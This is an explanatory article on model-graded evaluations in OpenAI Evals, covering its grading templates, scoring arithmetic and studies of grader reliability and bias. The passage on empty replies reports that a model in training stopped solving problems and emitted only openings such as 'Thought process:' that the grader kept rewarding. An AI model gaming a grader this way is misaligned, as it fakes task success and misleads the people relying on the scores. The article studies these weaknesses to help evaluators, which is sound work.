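# Model-graded evaluations in OpenAI Evals: how the built-in grading templates work and how reliable they are

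## What model-graded evaluations are and how a grading run works

A model-graded evaluation tests a language model by having a language model grade the answers. One model answers a set of questions. A second model, or the same model called again, then reads each answer and picks a verdict from a short fixed list, such as "Correct" or "Incorrect", and ordinary software counts the verdicts. The wider practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). OpenAI built a version of it into OpenAI Evals, the open-source testing framework it released with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The framework keeps its grading instructions in short text files, which anyone can reuse with their own questions.

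Code can grade some answers without a second model. *Getting Started with OpenAI Evals* (OpenAI, 2024) uses the example of asking what year Obama first won the presidency. The test data supply "2008" as the reference answer (the answer that counts as correct), and one line of code can check whether it appears in the completion (the tested model's output). If the request is for valid JSON, a structured data format, code can check the completion by trying to parse it. A request for a funny joke has no fixed string to match, so OpenAI suggests asking a model whether the joke is funny, having it reason step by step before answering yes or no, and passing the joke if the reply ends in "yes".

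String comparison can mark a correct answer wrong, even when the answer is short and factual. *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a tutorial from Portkey, which sells tools for language-model applications, builds an eval (a set of inputs plus a rule for scoring the outputs). A model lists the countries in a passage, and the software compares the list with a reference string. The model scored 76%, and Portkey listed the model, messy test data and the scoring method among the possible causes of the errors. A model that wrote "Spain, France" where the reference had "France, Spain" would lose the point.

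### What OpenAI released

OpenAI Evals combines software for running tests with a public registry of tests that outsiders could contribute to. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it used Evals to find shortcomings in its models and catch regressions, and that it hoped the framework would become a way to crowdsource benchmarks. It gave contributors ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as an example to follow. The only outside user it mentioned was the payments company Stripe, which used Evals alongside human review to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool.

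Contributors had a reason to hurry. Developers had to join a waitlist for GPT-4's programming interface, and the repository's early README, OpenAI's *Evals*, promised access for a limited time to people who contributed high-quality evals. TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023), a news report from the day after the launch, lamented that the work was otherwise voluntary. People who did not program could take part too, since an eval built on an existing template needed only data and a few settings. In a later README OpenAI stopped accepting evals with custom code but went on accepting custom model-graded files, so an outsider with a new way of scoring answers now had to express it as a prompt for a grader. (OpenAI later gave the name Evals to a hosted product as well, with graders of its own that the company is now retiring, according to OpenAI's *Graders*. That is separate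 software.)

The framework's *basic* templates compare strings:

- `Match` passes a completion that begins with a reference answer.
- `Includes` passes a completion that contains a reference answer anywhere.
- `FuzzyMatch` passes if either text contains the other.

Portkey's definitions of the first two are backwards. Under its definition of `Includes`, the completion "He won in 2008" would fail against the reference "2008", though the check is meant to accept such answers. These rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they don't account for meaning, so `Includes` would pass "It was 2012, not 2008" against the same reference.

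The *model-graded* templates use a language model, the grader, to make the comparison. OpenAI recommends them where good answers can vary a lot. In the launch announcement, it justified the method by saying that GPT-4 had proved "surprisingly capable of checking its own work", but it gave no figures to support that remark. It also listed among GPT-4's limitations a tendency to be confidently wrong and to skip double-checking when a mistake is likely. A model that doesn't check its answer unprompted may still find the error when a second prompt asks it to, though the announcement's remark doesn't establish how often. By 2024 OpenAI was more guarded, warning that model grading "will have an error rate" and telling users to validate it against human evaluation before running it at scale. Portkey goes further and recommends using a basic template wherever one can do the job, because model-graded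 templates are less reliable.

### One class, many templates

The best-known grading templates are `fact`, `closedqa` and `battle`. Roughly, `fact` compares an answer with a reference answer, `closedqa` checks an answer against a criterion, and `battle` picks the better of two answers. A single Python class called `ModelBasedClassify` runs all the model-graded templates. These three are short files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, that supply the class with different wording and labels. By contrast, the settings file for a `Match` eval points to a Python class named `Match`.

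A grading template for the joke example could look like this:

```yaml
joke:
  prompt: |-
    Is the joke below funny?
    Request: {input}
    Joke: {completion}
  input_outputs:
    input: completion
  choice_strings: ["Yes", "No"]
  choice_scores:
    "Yes": 1.0
    "No": 0.0
```

The `prompt` field holds the grading prompt, and the software replaces each name in curly braces with the matching text. The `input_outputs` field pairs questions with answers. Here, the text stored under `input` goes to the tested model, and the model's answer is stored under `completion`. A template that compares two answers has two such pairs. The `choice_strings` field lists the labels that count as a verdict. The optional `choice_scores` field assigns a number to each label; a template without it produces a count of each label but no average.

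The placeholders in curly braces also determine what the test data must contain. According to the repository's instructions for building an eval, which Spice AI republishes, every sample needs an `input`, and a model-graded eval also needs any other keys that appear in its prompt, unless the author has supplied them as fixed arguments. In the instructions' example, a small extract from the question-answering dataset CoQA, the file includes the different keys that `fact` and `closedqa` use, so either template can grade the same questions. An author can therefore often change how an eval grades answers by changing one line of settings. But this also means that two evals with the same questions and the same Python class can measure quite different things, and only the YAML file shows which.

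### From sample to score

A run goes through the following steps for each sample.

1. The software reads the sample from a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line.
2. It sends the `input` to the tested model and gets a completion back. The framework's term for the thing under test is a *completion function*, because it need not be a bare model. A chain of prompts or an agent built around a model will do.
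3. It fills in the grading prompt with the question, the completion and, if the template calls for one, the reference answer.
4. It sends the grading prompt to the grader, which writes a reply.
5. It looks in the reply for one of the allowed labels. That label is the *choice*.

Once all the samples are through, the software counts the choices. If the template assigns scores, it also averages them:

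$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $c_i$ is the choice for sample $i$, and $s$ is the number that `choice_scores` gives to that choice. Everything else in the grader's reply drops out at this point. A verdict that the grader reached after much hesitation weighs exactly as much as an obvious one.

Step 5 can be difficult because graders write prose. A reply that includes "this would be Correct if the table had no duplicates" might contain both labels, and the software has to identify which one is the verdict. An eval's author handles this with the `eval_type` setting, which has three possible values. With `cot_classify`, the grader reasons first and gives its label at the end ("cot" stands for chain of thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning). With `classify_cot`, the label comes first and the explanation follows. With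 `classify`, the grader returns only the label.

Portkey notes that `cot_classify` is the recommended value, and OpenAI's 2024 guide likewise advises letting the grader reason before it judges. Language models write a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A label written first can't draw on any written comparison of the answers, and the explanation that follows can only justify that label. When the reasoning comes first, the grader may already have worked out that two differently worded answers mean the same thing before it chooses a label. The added reasoning makes the reply longer, so it costs more and takes more time. `classify` is the cheapest of the three but leaves no explanation for a person to inspect later.

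### OpenAI's published example

The 2024 guide includes a complete run of one model-graded eval, `spider-sql`, with its log. Spider is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The eval uses 194 of these questions. The tested model sees a question and a description of the tables and has to write a query that answers the question.

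OpenAI ran the eval on gpt-3.5-turbo with a limit of 25 samples. The guide first has a GPT-4 model write new questions about car makers, but according to the log, the run used the registry's existing file. The log lists 50 requests to OpenAI's servers, two per sample, and 75 events, which fits three per sample: the model's answer, the grader's reply and the resulting choice. The run took about 15 seconds. The grader marked 20 answers Correct and 5 Incorrect, for a score of 0.8.

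The grader judged whether each SQL query was right by comparing its text with that of the reference query, without running either one. The eval's description includes a disclaimer that the grader may reject correct SQL or accept incorrect SQL. The eval could instead have run both queries on the database and compared the results.

It also turns out to matter. OpenAI printed the five rejected answers, and most of them look defensible:

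| Question | Reference query | Rejected answer | Do the results differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many countries are republics? | Counts rows where the form of government is exactly "Republic" | Counts rows where it contains "Republic" | Yes, if the table has entries such as "Federal Republic" |
| Details of the document "Robbin CV" | Looks the document up by name | Does the same, with an extra join to the table of templates | No, if the document's template appears exactly once in that table |
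| Professionals who live in Indiana or gave more than two treatments | Merges two separate queries | Uses one query with an "or" condition | No, if each professional has a unique ID |
| Which continent is Anguilla on? | Looks the country up by name | Looks it up by the code "AIA" | No, if the table uses the standard country codes |
| How many airlines are there? | Counts the rows | Counts the distinct airline names | No, if every row has a different name |

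A well-kept database would normally meet the conditions in the last four rows, but only running the queries would confirm it. If all four hold, gpt-3.5-turbo got 24 of the 25 questions right or arguably right by the grader's own tally, and its score should have been 0.96. Even the republics answer is based on a reasonable reading of the question.

OpenAI instead counted the "Robbin CV" verdict as a success for the eval because it considered the extra join unnecessary. But an unnecessary join affects only style unless it changes the result, and the model's instructions called for correct SQL without mentioning economy. OpenAI attributed a few of the other rejections to minor syntax differences and said they hinted at a need for model-graded evals. This is odd because `spider-sql` was already model-graded. Its settings name `ModelBasedClassify` as the class and `sql` as the grading template.

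As far as the log shows, gpt-3.5-turbo graded its own queries. The command for this run names only that model, and the configuration saved in the log lists no separate grader. In the same guide, OpenAI advises using a different model as the grader, and gives GPT-4 grading GPT-3.5 as an example. The usual worry about self-grading is that it will be too lenient. The visible mistakes here are too strict, but they are weak evidence against leniency because OpenAI printed only the failures, and any wrong queries that the grader accepted would be among the 20 passes. Self-grading also makes it harder to compare models. Someone who reran the command with `gpt-4` in place of `gpt-3.5-turbo` could be changing the grader as well as the tested model, and then couldn't tell which change had moved the score.

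Finally, 25 samples are very few. Treating them as a random draw from a larger pool of such questions, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08$$

so a range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.64 to 0.96. OpenAI's guide suggests building evals into the automatic checks that software has to pass before release, and a pass mark of, say, 0.75 would be close to meaningless at this sample size. Using all 194 problems would cut the standard error to about 0.03. It would do nothing about a grader that rejects equivalent queries, which would go on rejecting them at whatever rate it did before.

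## The fact, closedqa and battle templates

The `sql` template behind that score of 0.8 has the same layout as `fact`. Both give the grader a question, then an expert answer (the reference answer), then a submission (the completion). The `sql` grader can only reply Correct or Incorrect, while the `fact` grader must choose one of five letters, each describing a way the two answers can relate.

### Comparing with a reference answer: `fact`

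The grader compares the factual content of the two answers, under an instruction to "ignore any differences in style, grammar, or punctuation". Suppose the question is "Where and when was Ada Lovelace born?" and the reference answer is "London, 10 December 1815". These submissions would earn the five letters:

| Choice | How the submission relates to the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A subset of it, and fully consistent with it | "In London." |
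| B | A superset of it, and fully consistent with it | "London, on 10 December 1815. Lord Byron was her father." |
| C | Contains all the same details | "She was born on 10 December 1815, in London." |
| D | Disagrees with it | "London, 10 December 1816." |
| E | Differs, but not in a way that matters factually | "The capital of England, 10 December 1815." |

The last row is the least certain, because the grader already has to ignore differences of wording and could just as well choose C for that answer. E makes more sense for near misses such as rounded numbers, but `fact` has no rule for how close an answer must be. The grading prompt for SimpleQA, OpenAI's later benchmark of short factual questions, uses examples to show this. In the copy that Braintrust, a seller of evaluation tools, reproduces, 115k and 124k count as correct for a figure of 120k, but 113k does not. A grader using `fact`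 could class 124k as either a disagreement or a harmless difference, and it would be hard to show which was wrong.

It helps to treat each answer as a set of claims, $S$ for the submission and $R$ for the reference. Portkey does roughly this, writing A as $S \subseteq R$, B as $S \supseteq R$ and C as $S = R$. Read literally, those overlap, because two equal sets are also subsets of each other, so A and B have to mean *strictly* smaller and *strictly* larger. The more serious trouble is a gap. Two sets can share some members without either containing the other:

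$$S \not\subseteq R \quad \text{and} \quad R \not\subseteq S$$

"She was born in London, and Lord Byron was her father" is an answer of this kind. It isn't a subset, because the reference doesn't mention Byron, and it isn't a superset, because the date is missing. Nothing in it disagrees with the reference. E would fit only if the missing date didn't matter, but the date was half of the question. The grader still has to choose a letter. A is probably the least bad, but nothing in the prompt points to it, and two graders (or one grader on two runs) could easily differ. Such answers aren't unusual, because models that omit one detail often add another.

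Grading "I don't know" raises a similar problem. It makes no claims about Lovelace, so it is trivially a subset of any expert answer and can't contradict it. On a strict reading it gets an A, the same letter as "In London". *ReaRAG* (2025), a paper on question answering with retrieved documents, uses a grading prompt almost identical to `fact` but adds a sixth letter, F, for a submission that doesn't answer the question or is otherwise invalid. SimpleQA's prompt has a separate grade for answers that don't attempt the question.

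A complete answer can also be graded A. If the reference for the Lovelace question included the street, "London, 10 December 1815" would be a subset of it, though it fully answers the question. SimpleQA's prompt also covers this case by specifying that when the reference contains more than the question requires, the answer "only needs to contain the information that is in the question". With `fact`, an author has to trim the reference answers by hand to get the same effect.

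A false addition to a correct answer is probably the failure that matters most in practice. The submission "London, 10 December 1815, to the novelist Mary Shelley" is wrong because Lovelace's mother was Annabella Milbanke, but the reference doesn't mention her mother. The submission contains everything in the reference and contradicts none of it, so it is a B. Even a grader that can identify Lovelace's mother should choose B under the instructions, because D is for a disagreement between the two answers. Some graders will choose D anyway, and then the result depends on which facts the grader has learned.

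This problem gets worse as answers get longer. If a reference makes two claims and a model's answer makes twelve, two of which match, the other ten are not checked unless one contradicts the reference. `fact` measures agreement with a reference answer, which is a good proxy for accuracy only when the model's answer adds little to the reference.

How much a B matters depends on how the letters are scored. The `fact` file assigns them no scores, so the report gives only counts. Suppose 100 answers produce 20 As, 30 Bs, 35 Cs, 10 Ds and 5 Es. Someone who fails only the Ds gets 90%. Someone who wants the whole reference to be present accepts B, C and E and gets 70%. Someone who also distrusts additions accepts only C and E and gets 40%. All three could describe their figure as accuracy on `fact`. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, has a check with a prompt based on OpenAI's. By default it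 uses the most lenient of these rules and passes every letter except D, according to Promptfoo's *Factuality*. The Mary Shelley answer would pass there, and so would "I don't know" if the grader gave it an A.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. Its prompts for GPT-4 include five choices worded much like those in `fact`. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels on average, with a weighted F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets between 0.50 and 0.56. On one set of question-answering data it scored only 0.66. But the comparison used just two labels, hallucinated or not, so a grader could do well on it and still often confuse letters such as A and C.

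### Checking one criterion: `closedqa`

"Closed QA" is short for closed-domain question answering, where the tested model receives a question and a passage that should contain everything needed to answer it. The template has three criteria, which are relevance (whether the answer comes from the material supplied), conciseness and correctness. The grading prompt includes the task, the submission and only one of these criteria, and it has no slot for a reference answer. The grader reasons about whether the submission meets the criterion and finishes with Y or N, and the score is the share of Ys.

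The criterion in `closedqa` can be about anything, because the software inserts it into the prompt just as it inserts the question. Promptfoo's *Model-graded Closed QA*, which documents a check built on the same prompt, gives the example "Provides a clear answer without hedging or uncertainty", which has nothing to do with passages. The repository's instructions, in the copy on Spice AI, likewise suggest reusing `closedqa` by editing only its arguments. An author can set one criterion for the whole run in those arguments, or put a different one in each sample. A list of criteria applied one at a time works as a rubric, like one a teacher might use to mark essays.

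Portkey says the Y or N represents the output's accuracy, which is true only for the correctness criterion. Under a conciseness criterion, "Paris, 1820" could get a Y as an answer to the Lovelace question even though it is wrong.

Checking criteria separately makes each verdict easier to interpret, but the resulting percentages don't show how many answers meet all the criteria. If 80% of answers are relevant and 80% are correct, the share that are both could be anything from 60% to 80%. To find out, the author has to match up the verdicts for each sample in the logs. Putting both conditions into a single criterion avoids that work, but then an N doesn't show which condition failed.

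OpenAI points to the settings file for its CoQA extract as an illustration of how the templates differ. CoQA consists of passages with questions about them, and a record that served both `fact` and `closedqa` could look like this (the content is invented, to stay with Lovelace):

```json
{
  "input": "Ada Lovelace was born in London on 10 December 1815. Her father was Lord Byron. Question: Where and when was she born?",
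  "ideal": "London, 10 December 1815",
  "criteria": "correctness: is the answer correct?"
}
```

The `fact` template gives the grader `input` and `ideal`, while `closedqa` gives it `input` and `criteria` but not the reference answer, even though that answer is in the same file. If the tested model answers "London", which is only half the answer, the obvious choice for a grader using `fact` is A. A grader using `closedqa` has to decide whether half an answer is correct, and the criterion doesn't help.

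In this record, the grader can check the date against the passage, which is part of `input`. Without the passage, it has to rely on its own knowledge. Braintrust's *Namespace*, the reference page for an adapted version of the template, describes the test as "using knowledge built into the model". If the grader has Lovelace's birth year as 1816, it will pass answers that give 1816 and fail the ones that give 1815. A model that grades its own answers may well make the same error both times, and the score won't show it. Similarly, if the grader can't solve a mathematics problem, a Y means only that it found no error in the answer. It also can't decline to judge, because Y and N are the only choices.

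When a reference answer exists, a fairly simple way around this is to write that answer into the criterion: "The answer gives London and 10 December 1815." The grader then doesn't need to know anything about Lovelace. This also handles the answer that fitted none of the letters in `fact`, because London plus Byron without a date now gets an N. It doesn't catch the false claim involving Mary Shelley. A second criterion, "The answer contains no false statements", could catch it, but the grader would again need outside knowledge to check.

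### Comparing two answers: `battle`

`battle` uses neither a reference answer nor a criterion. The grader receives two prompts, each with a response, and outputs whether the first response is better than the second. "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores 0, so the average is the share of pairs in which the grader rated the first response better.

The two prompts may differ, so an eval author can test whether longer instructions help by giving the same model both versions of each question and having the grader compare the results. (To compare two models, the author can store one model's answers in the test data.) But the template also accepts prompts that ask for different things, such as "Explain photosynthesis" and "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old". The better explanation for a child is likely to be the worse one for a biology student, and the grader has no instructions on whether to reward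 accuracy, clarity or success at each separate task. Braintrust's adapted version rules out mismatched tasks by using a single instructions field. Its grader decides whether an output carries out those instructions better than the expected answer does.

The battle template has no option for a tie. The grader must say whether the first response is better than the second, so if the two are equally good, a grader that takes the question literally answers "No", and the tie counts against the first response.

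Suppose the first response is better in 40% of pairs, the second is better in 30%, and the remaining 30% are ties. A literal-minded grader with perfect judgement would report 0.40. Anyone who takes 0.5 as the break-even point would conclude that the first set of responses had lost, when in fact it had won more often than it lost. Exchanging the two sets gives 0.30. In general, if $t$ is the share of ties, the two scores add up to

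$$\text{score}_{\text{original}} + \text{score}_{\text{swapped}} = 1 - t$$

so running the eval in both orders would recover the missing ties, provided the grader really is that literal. If it instead picks whichever response it saw first when it can't decide, the ties push both scores up, and the sum comes out above 1.

`battle` sends each pair to the grader once, in the order given in the data, and doesn't swap the order itself. To get the second run, an eval author has to copy the data with the prompts exchanged and compare the two reports by hand. Without that run, a `battle` score can't separate a better response from one that benefited from its position in the prompt. Pairs whose verdict changes with the order are also worth reading individually, because the grader had no stable preference there.

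### Patterns for new templates

The more specific templates are mostly useful as examples to copy. `sql` is a starting point for evals that have a reference answer and need a plain verdict instead of five letters. `humor`, which the repository's instructions give as the example to follow, is for qualities that have no reference answer. `security` has the grader judge whether an output is malicious and offers the choices "Yes", "No" and "Unsure", so the grader can report uncertainty, which `closedqa` and `battle` don't allow. Anyone copying a template needs to check that any scores attached to the labels fit the new question, because "Yes" is a good result for a joke but a bad one for an output under a security check. The finished file goes in the registry's folder of model-graded templates. OpenAI asks authors to raise an eval's version number whenever they change it, so that people don't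 compare scores from different versions as if they came from the same test. For a model-graded eval, even rewording the grading prompt calls for a new number.

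## How reliable the graders are: meta-evaluation and known biases

Rewording a grading prompt can change how often the grader is wrong, and an ordinary run doesn't show this. In the repository's instructions, as copied on Spice AI, OpenAI therefore recommends that every contributed model-graded eval include *choice labels*, which record the choice a person thinks the grader should have made for each sample. Comparing the grader's choices with these labels is a meta-evaluation, which tests the grader instead of the model being evaluated.

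### Choice labels and metascores

The instructions use an eval that grades jokes, `joke-fruits`, as their example. Its labelled data file has a `choice` key, which the ordinary eval ignores. A companion eval, `joke-fruits-meta`, reads that key and reports a *metascore*, the share of the grader's choices that match the labels. OpenAI says a good eval should have a metascore close to 1.0, but the instructions don't give one for any template. The labels in the example are only illustrative, since OpenAI introduces them with the words "pretending that these jokes are actually funny". So someone who uses `fact` or `battle` from these instructions gets a grading prompt and a target metascore, but no estimate of how often the prompt leads to a wrong verdict.

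A high metascore can also be nearly worthless. If people labelled 90 of 100 jokes "Yes", a grader that answers "Yes" to everything scores 0.90 without reading a single joke. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the two graders would reach if each assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. For the grader that always answers "Yes", both are 0.90 and kappa is 0.

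The metascore also applies only to the grader model tested. The command in the instructions runs the meta-eval on `gpt-3.5-turbo`, so the result doesn't show how well `gpt-4` would grade with the same prompt. Scores based on few labels are imprecise. Matching 19 labels out of 20 gives a metascore of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 0.99.

Two automated graders can agree because they make the same mistakes, so comparing them doesn't replace a check against human judgment. *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of whether chat assistants notice time-sensitive dangers, reports both kinds of check. Two automated graders agreed on 952 of 986 responses (96.55%, kappa 0.93) once the labels were reduced to whether the assistant had caught the danger. The paper describes the 96.55% only as consistency between automated judges. When a human annotator audited labels on another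 of the study's datasets, kappa was only 0.53. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because the datasets differ and there was just one annotator.

### Position bias in `battle`

`battle` shows the grader two responses in a fixed order, which makes it the template most exposed to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to produce pairs of similar quality, and showing each pair to a grader in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for only 24%, and it mostly chose whichever answer came first. Answers of similar quality are the hardest to compare, so these figures overstate the problem for pairs with a clear winner.

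The order of the answers could still decide a comparison. Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that, with ChatGPT as the grader, choosing the order could make the much smaller Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

All of those graders are obsolete, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes how Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Most had failed or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Turner's examples, such as miscounted letters and invented references, don't include grader biases, so position bias needs to be measured separately on recent models.

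There is one from August 2026. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had 19 models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals and give the probability that each proposal was the better one. They swapped the order and recorded how far the probability moved. They also repeated the question in the *same* order, a control that many discussions of position bias leave out, because a grader's answer can change from one run to the next for no reason at all. These are the average movements, in percentage points, for some of the models:

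| Grader | Order swapped | Same order, asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 |

For Fable 5, swapping the order made no more difference than asking again, so there is no visible position bias. For GPT-5.6-luna, swapping made twice as much difference as asking again. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's variation is ordinary inconsistency, which a swap can't fix, although the first column alone makes it look badly biased. Position bias now varies by grader, so anyone running `battle` has to measure it for the one they use.

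The arithmetic of swapping is simple. Suppose a grader picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. `battle` reports 0.60 for whichever system comes first. In the other order the same system wins 40% of the time, and the average comes out right:

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.40}{2} = 0.50$$

But averaging doesn't correct the verdicts that the bias affected. A grader could produce that 60% by choosing by position in a fifth of pairs and on merit in the other four fifths. If system X gives the better answer in 70% of pairs, it scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$ when it comes first and $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ when it comes second. The average is 0.66, which puts the right system ahead but understates its lead. In the extreme case, a grader that always picks the first answer gives every system an average of 0.50. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders and still found that the models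 most sensitive to order tended to be the least accurate (a correlation of −0.46).

### Length, style and the wrong criterion

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a bias toward long answers, because it doesn't change their length. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and added the reworded version to the original answer, which made the answer longer without adding any information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the longer version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

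This matters for `battle` because its grading prompt has no instruction about length. In `closedqa`, the conciseness criterion should count against padding, but under a vaguer criterion, such as helpfulness, a grader can treat length as evidence of effort. An eval author can easily check for this by padding a few answers and seeing whether their verdicts change.

A model grader may still consider something it was instructed to ignore. In *TASTE*, each proposal responded to a research question, and the rubric included an instruction not to dwell on how well a proposal answered that question. The models received this rubric, but when both proposals in a pair came from the same question, 42% of their written justifications still rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question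 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, averaged over five models.

The size of that gain is very uncertain because the sample had only 18 pairs. `battle` always shows the grader both prompts, and `closedqa` always includes the task, so an author who wants a verdict on tone or clarity alone may do better with a custom template that omits the question than with one that tells the grader to ignore it.

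### Models that grade their own answers

In the `spider-sql` run, gpt-3.5-turbo apparently graded its own queries. OpenAI's guide advises against this, though it also calls using a model to grade itself "a viable strategy" for open-ended questions.

A grader may favour text written by itself or by a similar model, a bias called self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of news articles. They asked models which of two summaries was their own and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with that ability, which makes recognition a plausible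 cause of the preference.

However, a model that prefers its own answers may be right. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a fair grader should favour GPT-4's, even when the grader is GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers higher win rates than people did, by about 10% and 25%, but they thought their data too limited to call it a bias.

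Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models' preference for their own answers is deserved, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where software can establish which answer is correct. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was deserved. The preference was harmful when a model had answered wrongly and still favoured its own answer. This happened less when the grader reasoned at length before judging, which is another argument for `cot_classify`.

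Self-grading is riskiest on the questions the tested model gets wrong, which are the ones an eval is meant to find. Using a different model as the grader helps, provided it doesn't make the same errors.

### Missing reference answers and empty replies

The same difficulty affects `closedqa` whichever model does the grading, because the template supplies no reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers. The professionals then judged 1,200 model responses to those questions and to some from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chat benchmark. Graders agreed with the professionals much less often on questions the graders couldn't answer correctly themselves. Reference answers helped, but their quality mattered. A weaker grader with references written by people agreed with the professionals better than a stronger grader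 with references written by a model.

On specialised questions, therefore, better reference answers seem to improve an eval more than a better grader does, although writing them takes an expert's time and upgrading the grader means changing only one setting. RAND likewise lists poor agreement with experts among the weaknesses of existing LLM judges, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

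Graders can pass a response that contains no answer, even when they have a reference answer to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied graders that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and judge whether the response is correct. A response consisting only of a colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:", often passed. The researchers noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced only short openings like these, which the grader kept rewarding. Leading commercial models had this weakness, as did models trained specifically to grade.

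Their graders gave a verdict of right or wrong. The `fact` template, with its five choices, is if anything more vulnerable, because on a strict reading a completion containing only a colon earns an A, as does "I don't know". A few lines of code that reject empty or very short completions before grading would catch the crudest cases. Adding some empty answers to the labelled data would also help, because people writing choice labels for real completions may never see one.

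### How often graders agree with people

However, one influential result supports model grading. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. This is closer to the situation in `battle`, where the grader has to pick a side even when a person would call the answers equal.

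A grader can match the human agreement rate and still judge less well than a person. When experts disagree a fifth of the time, a grader can reach 85% agreement by picking the answers most experts prefer, and the comparison can't reveal errors that graders and experts share. The result does support using GPT-4 in place of another annotator for ordinary chat questions, where no single answer is correct and most people can tell a good answer from a poor one.

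Grading is easier when the requirements are specific. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle physical risks, breaks each judgment into parts: whether the response identifies the source of the risk, whether its next action is appropriate, and whether it asks the right clarifying question or respects the safety constraints. Two experts scored the responses independently and then settled their differences. By their labels, one of the benchmark's two tracks had 49 passes and 51 failures, so a grader that passed everything would be right only about half the time. Of the graders tested, GPT-5 agreed most with the experts. On that track it wrongly passed 3 of the 51 failures (5.9%), though the 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 16%.

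*TASTE*, by contrast, relies on the preferences of experienced safety researchers and has no correct answers to look up. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure at 77% without having anyone take the test. They took scores for the two proposals from researchers who hadn't discussed them with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. A more conventional comparison, limited to pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%, but it covers only 50 pairs.

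The other models did worse, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking among them means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were both near chance, although they are among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents, which suggests that performance on other tasks is a poor basis for choosing a grader.

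A reader who commented on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion they had for 15 proposals. The reader also said that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. With more time, both the researchers and the model might score higher, but the effect on the gap between them is unknown.

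The level of agreement between the researchers' own first impressions may be the more useful result for anyone writing choice labels. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, they agreed on 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. In about a sixth of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal. If an eval had used those first impressions as labels, even a perfect grader couldn't have reached a metascore near 1.0. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgments, agreement rose to 68%.

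### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An author can use good labels both to certify a grader and to correct its scores. Correcting the scores requires counting the two kinds of error separately, which a metascore doesn't do.

Suppose a `closedqa` grader passes 95% of right answers but rejects only 60% of wrong ones, and it reports a score of 0.80. If $\theta$ is the true share of right answers, the passes consist of 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones:

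$$0.80 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.40\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

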